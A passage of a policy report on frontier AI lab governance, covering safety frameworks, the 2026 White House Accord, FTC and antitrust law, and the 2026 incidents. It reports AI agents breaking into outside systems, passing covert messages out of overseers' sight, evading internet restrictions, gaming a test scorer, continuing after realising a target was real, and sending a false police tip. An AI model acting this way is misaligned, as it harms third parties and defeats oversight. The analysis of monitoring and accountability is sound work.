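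Companies received some of their lowest marks for defining how much risk they would accept, a central part of the Seoul pledge. All scored below 25%, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe". Suppose a company promises to stop if its model poses a "severe" cyber risk, and tests show that the model can break into one corporate network in five. The company can decide that this isn't severe, and nobody can prove otherwise. Many frameworks also say only that the company "may consider" steps such as a pause. Several measure risk relative to competitors' models, so if all the companies lower their standards together, each can say it has added no risk.

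A company with a good framework may also fail to follow it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. It released the model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although its framework included a commitment to share such results. The final version of the framework, in August 2025, left out the thresholds.

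The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they explain their reasons publicly. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification. On a plain reading, an unexplained weakening breaks the Seoul pledge even if the original wording was vague.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay outside reviewers to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commission such reviews.

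### The promise to stop

Companies have since retreated from the most demanding part of the pledge, the promise to hold back a model they cannot make safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, as models of a race would predict. This suggests that these companies never treated the Seoul text, which has no exception for competitors, as a rule that bound them all.

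The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The leading companies did best on sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, the weakest area, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.

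These grades are harder to check than the White House scores. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't trace a C back to particular facts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns, and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The three companies that failed are all among these four. They may have scored lower because they are less careful than the others or because they gave the institute less information.

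Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. That complaint is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still had no full safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

### Where the graders disagree

The three assessments cover different periods and different things, and some companies appear in only one or two of them.

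| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Content of Seoul framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
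| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

OpenAI scored lower in the second column than in the first because the two studies used different standards, not because the company got worse. Wang and colleagues compared OpenAI with its own promises and gave a full point for adequate evidence, while Stelling and colleagues compared its framework with what a mature high-risk industry would write down. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in all three assessments.

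The assessments rank Google and Meta differently. Google is well ahead on the White House promises and in the institute's index, while Meta is one point ahead on the content of its framework. Meta's framework describes step by step how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The one-point difference means little, because the scoring involves judgement. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

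The sharpest disagreement is about xAI. Its framework received the second-highest mark of the 12 for modelling how risks could lead to harm, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, never published the framework it promised in Seoul, yet the reviewers graded it above xAI. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation.

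Despite these differences, the assessments support a conclusion similar to the one from Responsible Care. AI companies have mostly kept promises that are easy to keep or help sell their products, such as labelling images and describing what a model can do, and have backed away from the promise that could delay a product.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be specific, suit the companies that sign them and let the public verify the results. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026, follows some of this advice. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House has since listed under SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments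 but have not signed the accord.

The accord begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to the extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It then sets out four layers of control. CNA reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates for parts of each layer.

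| Layer | What the Accord contains | Milestone from 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
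| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The remaining clauses provide for the companies to meet to discuss standards. The signatories also say that "it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law later, and that they are committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them.

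Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the Accord's four layers as things companies "should" establish. That word is accurate because the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The Accord's third layer, which calls for an outside auditor, is more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments, since a company either has one or doesn't. But each company chooses its own auditor, whereas the Global Network Initiative at least limits its members to an approved list of assessors. Under the Accord, a lab could hire a consultancy that already earns millions from it for other work, and the public would have to judge whether that consultancy is independent.

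The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the body that questions the company, which Bovens calls the forum, is inside the company. Independent directors can be demanding and can dismiss a chief executive, which no AI alliance can do. But neither the other signatories nor the public has a right to see what the auditor finds. For now, the Accord is a promise by six companies to govern themselves in roughly the same way.

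The boldest promise in the document is in the first layer, where signatories commit to ensuring that their models don't hack. Because this is a promise about a result, a company will have broken it if its model breaks into somebody's computer system next year. Three of the signatories had already reported roughly similar incidents before they signed. The December milestone is much easier to meet, since a company only has to announce a process by the end of the year.

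Accounts differ slightly on who set the deadline for hiring auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the administration's AI task force, SI Force, set it, while CNA reports that the companies agreed to it. Neither account mentions a penalty for missing it.

As of early December 2026, neither date had passed, so nobody could yet say whether the companies had met them. Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor but probably not to carry out a serious audit, and the milestones set no date for the first audit. Of the five steps, only the process for internal controls has to be announced. A company could form a team, hire an auditor, hold a board meeting and adopt standards without telling anyone, and graders would again have to decide how to score a company that had disclosed nothing. To remedy this, Wang and colleagues suggested that each company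 publish a report six months after signing, which for the Accord would be the end of March 2027.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Compliance with the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 is much harder to assess. In September, King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could agree on principles. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the text was then developed in confidential discussions organised by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts meetings on international affairs. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part in the drafting.

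Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists the ten principles, which in summary are these:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI should serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and should not go unchecked.
5. Humans should remain accountable when the stakes are highest.
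6. The principles apply in both the physical and the digital world.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. It can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

Reports of the launch name companies that helped to develop the principles, but no signatories. Helping to draft principles is a weaker commitment than signing them, which matters if one of these companies later ignores them. The launch announcement also mentions nobody who will check whether companies follow the principles.

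Most of the principles are too vague to score with any rubric. A company could test a model for a week or a year before releasing it and call either prudent. One passage outside the list is more concrete. It states that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement, and that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable. But it doesn't specify to whom, and the limits can't take effect until governments agree on them.

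*King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions of values. As a statement of values, the text doesn't require anyone to check whether firms comply. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a reviewer for the AI Safety Index, also welcomed it, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies can't keep deciding alone what happens.

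### When a broken promise is deception

Voluntary promises can have legal consequences in the US. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

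The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary schemes before. Companies could choose whether to join Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States, but the FTC could act against any that falsely claimed to follow its rules. It could enforce an AI pledge the same way. Suppose a lab tells customers that an independent auditor is checking its models, and a hospital buys its system partly for that reason. If no such auditor exists, the lab has made a false statement about a fact that mattered to the buyer.

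Most of the promises in this section would make weaker cases. Nobody can show that a company doesn't believe in prudence, and a company that "aims" to hold a board meeting can miss the date without having lied. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, many of whom have never heard of the Accord. Customers and rivals can't bring a case under Section 5, so such a case depends on whether the FTC chooses to act.

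Even if the FTC wins, a first offence usually leads to an order to stop the deception, without a fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its main route through the courts to recover consumers' money. Another route remains, but it is slower and covers only conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent.

A company can be fined only if it violates an order it is already under, at a little over $50,000 per violation. Deterring the $300 million breach in the earlier example required a sanction of $1.5 billion, which would take about 30,000 such violations.

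Facebook's case shows how slow FTC enforcement is and how severe it can become. In 2011 the company settled FTC charges that it had broken its promises about users' privacy. It paid no fine but accepted 20 years of outside assessments. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A similar order against an AI lab would bring in an outside assessor whom the lab could not simply dismiss, which is more than the Accord provides. But the lab would first have to break a promise clear enough for the FTC to prove the breach. Stelling and colleagues observe that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability. This gives its lawyers good reason to keep the next joint pledge vague.

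## How single-firm governance held up in the incidents of 2026

The White House Accord leaves each signatory to police itself, and the events of 2026 are some evidence of how well AI companies do that. Between April and July, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. (An agent is a model that can complete tasks by taking actions, such as running code or browsing the web.) The agents were doing internal tests or research, and nobody had told them to attack an outsider. If single-firm governance works, such incidents should be rare, and the company should find and report them quickly.

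### The tools a company uses on itself

Most leading developers have a safety framework like those promised in Seoul. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

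Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is about public safety, not profit, but like lab A's reasoning in the earlier example, it leads a developer to keep going as long as a rival does.

A board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to run the company without its staff. In 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

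OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business, and a Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It is unclear whether the trustees would resist pressure from staff and investors any better than OpenAI's directors did.

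Many of these tools take effect when a company wants to release a model, but a company may use a model internally for months before that, or never release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that governance of this internal use "appears absent". It called for companies to extend their safety frameworks to internal use, limit who could use the most capable models, and set up a board and a team to oversee them. Its main concern was that a model with hidden aims would take over AI research unnoticed. The agents in 2026 were mostly trying to pass a test or answer a question, but they too ran without the safeguards that companies put on public products.

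### Who noticed, and how long it took

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme.

| Incident | Who noticed | When those affected and the public learned of it | Who investigated | What followed |
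|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told the public on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, after 10 days | Both companies; outside advisers and researchers whom OpenAI brought in | OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls |
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, after 83 days; the prime minister told the public on 24 September | Australian government agencies | A taskforce, a rapid review and plans for an AI safety law in 2027 |
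| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, in a review on 23 and 24 July | Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, at least three months after some of the first activity | Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular; talks with METR about a review | Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and expanded monitoring |

Three cases from two companies cannot establish how the industry behaves, and they don't show how quickly Google or Meta finds or discloses incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly said that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. The companies also wrote most of the record themselves. Only the Medicare case is documented at length by another source, in almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in Australia's parliament. A company that searches hard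 for incidents and publishes them will also look worse than one that never searches.

Finding an incident took much longer than reporting it in two of the three cases. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. But OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Publicity may explain the difference. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion, and Anthropic was acting just after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas nobody in Australia knew about the breach. OpenAI may also have had a backlog, because it was searching billions of training and test runs that summer.

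#### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI could have acted long before Hugging Face raised the alarm. On 12 May one of its agents left a note for other agents on an internal service that was not meant for messages. By late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet against the rules. But the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or did not grasp their importance. After they had the service rebuilt, the tests resumed, and within days the agents were communicating again.

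OpenAI was slow to suspect itself even after the breach was public. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The software developer Simon Willison writes that OpenAI learned of its own involvement when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

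OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but the agents mainly responsible came from a research model that the company never intended to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the company briefed the committee regularly on the new controls and planned to bring it the finished review, so the committee's recorded involvement began after the damage.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company later estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results come from OpenAI's own testing, done when it knew what to look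 for.

Both companies had a reason to remove some safeguards, because they wanted to measure what a model could do at its most dangerous. That explains why the models were freer to attack, but not why nobody was watching closely, since a monitor that only raises an alarm does not lower a model's score.

#### What only the company could find

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence here for single-firm governance. The company's review found six test runs in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have found out without the review.

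The same disclosure shows why a company should not be the only judge of its conduct. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. It therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to do what their developers intend. It also listed several ways in which the incidents compared favourably with OpenAI's. But the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, realised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, while the newest stopped when it concluded the same. An outside reviewer might have given more weight to Opus 4.7's conduct and less to the comparison with a competitor.

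In October, Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The White House responded that notification was "not optional", according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic had signed the Accord less than two weeks earlier, but none of the Accord's four layers of control includes a duty to notify anyone.

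#### Delays on the Australian side

The Medicare portal held statistics, not patients' files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The agent was researching medical spending for a task when it gained access to public and non-public material. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still objected strongly to OpenAI's delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

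OpenAI sent its notice to an email address where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the notice took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The public learned of the breach two weeks after the email, so OpenAI caused most of the delay but not all of it. Information Age reports that government staff meanwhile worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

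### What the alliances did

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of these incidents record no action by the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI or any other alliance. They mention a security company, a testing partner, outside researchers and the companies' own committees. The Australian chronology likewise describes dealings between OpenAI and government agencies, with no alliance involved.

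The alliances may still have played a part, since the Forum's members exchange warnings in private and a company might not mention one publicly. But in Anthropic's case, at least, OpenAI's blog post two days earlier was enough to prompt the review without an alliance.

An alliance could not have passed on a warning that OpenAI's leaders had not understood. A stricter alliance might have helped earlier by requiring members to report within days any agent that got out of a test environment. The team that saw the first signs in May would then have had a reason to raise them with someone senior. Inspections every two years, like INPO's, would have been too infrequent to deal with agents that regained internet access within days of losing it.

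The Medicare case suggests a more modest job for the labs, which could jointly keep a list of contacts in governments and large companies so that a breach notice does not end up in a public inbox. The list would cost little and reveal no trade secrets, and no member would have a reason to cheat.

### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It moved staff to security and safety work and locked away the research model that caused the breach. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first evidence and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

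OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. By 25 September the company had disclosed the incident and announced a broader pause in training, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reports followed days later that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

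No law required any of this, and the simplest models of a race predict that a lab will not stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic had even dropped its written pledge to pause. The quick response in September also suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved since May, when a warning took almost two months to have any effect.

The pauses are weaker evidence of restraint for the public's sake. OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so the company was protecting itself as well as others, as chemical makers do when they prevent accidents. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as self-protection because a finished model could have earned revenue, though a model that exceeds its authority could also drive customers away.

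OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Its new rules set out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Following this clear rule in May would probably have prevented the breach. But OpenAI can change it without asking anyone, as Anthropic did with its pledge. The calls for rivals to slow down together came in September, after both companies had paused alone.

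### Investigators by invitation

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the Hugging Face incident. The two groups received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and spoke to staff. Their 91-page report found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

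METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. This corrected OpenAI's public statement in July that the models broke in to get the solutions. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

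OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May, the response on 5 July and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. The investigators examined the models' behaviour, while OpenAI largely judged its own management. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions the company had given the agents and contained less technical detail than Hugging Face's.

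Earlier outside testing had even less chance of catching the problem. On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the breach. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. It tested the model through the kind of connection customers use. Also on 26 June, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to the service they were using as a message board, and an evaluator who sees only a finished model cannot notice that kind of activity.

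### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have since given them quite different terms.

Anthropic began with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what Anthropic removed.

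These terms followed some bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything about its safety work, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

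OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research, which issued the 2025 warning about internal use, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

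Several researchers said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

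*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which show how the restrictions work in practice. Suppose an OpenAI engineer who is not on the company's approved list tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that somebody switched off a monitor during a test. The researcher must bring OpenAI in before discussing the claim in any substance. Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

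The trouble in May shows why those conversations matter. It came from a separate research model, so an evaluator who could study only the largest training run might have missed it altogether. An evaluator who could talk freely to employees and read their messages might have passed the early signs on to the people in charge.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. In October, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were hampering safety work. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but colleagues who watched the dispute have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

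Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but not Altman's earlier promise. That seems right, since the Accord asks for only one outside auditor or evaluator and OpenAI has four credible ones looking at important questions. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. However, an outsider may be unable to tell whether OpenAI withheld something for a permitted reason or because it was unfavourable.

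Both companies still choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. An evaluator can ask questions and publish a judgement, which would satisfy much of Bovens's definition of accountability, but neither programme lets it stop a training run. METR's position at both companies could still be useful to an alliance, because the same people would see how two rivals handle similar risks. METR would need permission from both companies to compare them in public.

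### Investigators who need no invitation

After the Accord was signed, the Federal Trade Commission said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers their technology may pose to consumers. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents, so it could examine the months that METR and Redwood were not asked about. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the limits on the agency's power to fine a first offender also apply here.

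The agency's independence is also in doubt. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, serves on Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the president said would keep the United States dominant in AI. Ferguson may still pursue the companies vigorously, but his two roles could conflict.

California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI may dispute the number of incidents and which ones should count. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal records and question witnesses under oath, and a court could then compare the company's published account with what its staff knew at the time.

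## What competition law allows rival labs to agree

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided independently to pause some of their training in the summer of 2026. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, lets any company slow down on its own. If the two had agreed to pause together, they might have broken the law, because it treats competition as good for the public and agreements to reduce competition as harmful. Yet the models of an AI race suggest that careful labs need such agreements.

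### Agreements in restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff also has to prove an agreement, because companies don't break Section 1 merely by behaving alike, but the agreement can be as informal as a nod.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se. A plaintiff then needs to prove only that the agreement existed, and the defendants' reasons don't matter. If three bakers agree to bake no more than 1,000 loaves a day each, the agreement is illegal even if they wanted to reduce waste. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, the defendants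 can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder agreement would have helped as much.

Public safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected any defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. A lab would therefore not win merely by showing that a race between labs makes disaster more likely. It would do better to argue that hospitals and banks cannot judge a model's safety for themselves and will buy more AI once labs meet a common standard.

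The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general, customers and competitors can all sue labs over an anticompetitive agreement, and private plaintiffs who win can receive three times their losses. In a hypothetical case, if an illegal slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 20 million people for six months, they would lose $120 million and the labs could owe them $360 million. A lab that deceives customers about a safety promise usually pays the FTC no fine for a first offence, so keeping a joint promise to slow down can cost a lab more than breaking it.

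### Standards written by private bodies

Rivals often agree on technical standards, and courts usually judge these agreements by the rule of reason. The leading case is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit for electrical wiring and wanted the code to permit it. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

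The steel companies had obeyed the association's rules. Allied Tube, the largest of them, argued that it was in effect lobbying governments, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court disagreed, because companies with a financial interest in the outcome had made the decision inside a private body. It added that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a stake in the result from biasing it. An alliance of AI labs that adopted a test only its own members' models could pass would have difficulty meeting those conditions.

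How members use a standard also matters. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association had refused to approve a company's gas burner, and gas suppliers among its members would not provide gas for the burner. The Supreme Court let the company's claim go ahead. The equivalent in AI would be an alliance whose cloud companies refused to host any model the alliance had not certified. Customers who each decide to buy only from members create much less legal risk, and their decisions can still make expulsion expensive.

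### From sharing warnings to limiting speed

An agreement between labs carries more legal risk the more it limits what they can develop and sell. Sharing data about threats carries the least risk, because a list of jailbreaks or fraudulent accounts reveals nothing about prices and each lab still decides how to respond. Felstead considers serious antitrust trouble unlikely in this case unless the labs also share sensitive information. For example, a lab that gives a rival early access to a model may reveal when it plans to launch.

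The Frontier Model Forum has still been cautious. Its director told Congress that members had discussed how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Countering it could mean that several labs refuse to serve the same customer, which resembles a boycott.

Agreeing on common tests is also fairly safe under competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025, and neither had to change its plans as a result. The legal risk rises if only the largest labs can afford a test, or if the labs also agree on what to do when a model fails it.

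Three labs might promise not to release any model that fails a common test for help with biological weapons. Felstead analyses a similar scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a lab whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it, and the other labs would stop work on similar models. A lab that stops alone under public pressure does not break competition law, because it has not joined an agreement, and neither do labs that stop because a law requires it. But if the labs sign a contract with each other to stop, a court could well treat it as a per se illegal limit on output.

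Labs would have a better case if each signed a separate agreement with the same independent auditor, who applied objective tests. A court might still see a joint limit on output, because one lab's failed test would halt another lab's work, but the labs could plausibly argue for the rule of reason. A lab's promise to stop work only on its own failed models should therefore be easier to defend than a promise to stop whenever a rival's model fails.

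A joint limit on the pace of development, such as a cap on the computing power used in each training run, is the riskiest agreement legally because it holds back models that nobody has found dangerous. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint promise to invest in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. Courts have exempted some limits on output from the per se rule, either because they had little experience with that kind of arrangement or because the product could not exist without an agreement, as a sports league needs agreed rules. AI models exist without an agreement, so labs would have to argue that courts have little experience with arrangements like theirs.

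In Gan's model of three racing labs, adding a common limit on research reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than a rule on safety work alone. If the model is right, an agreement that includes a limit on research would benefit the public most, but it is also the most likely to be illegal.

### The dispute over a waiver

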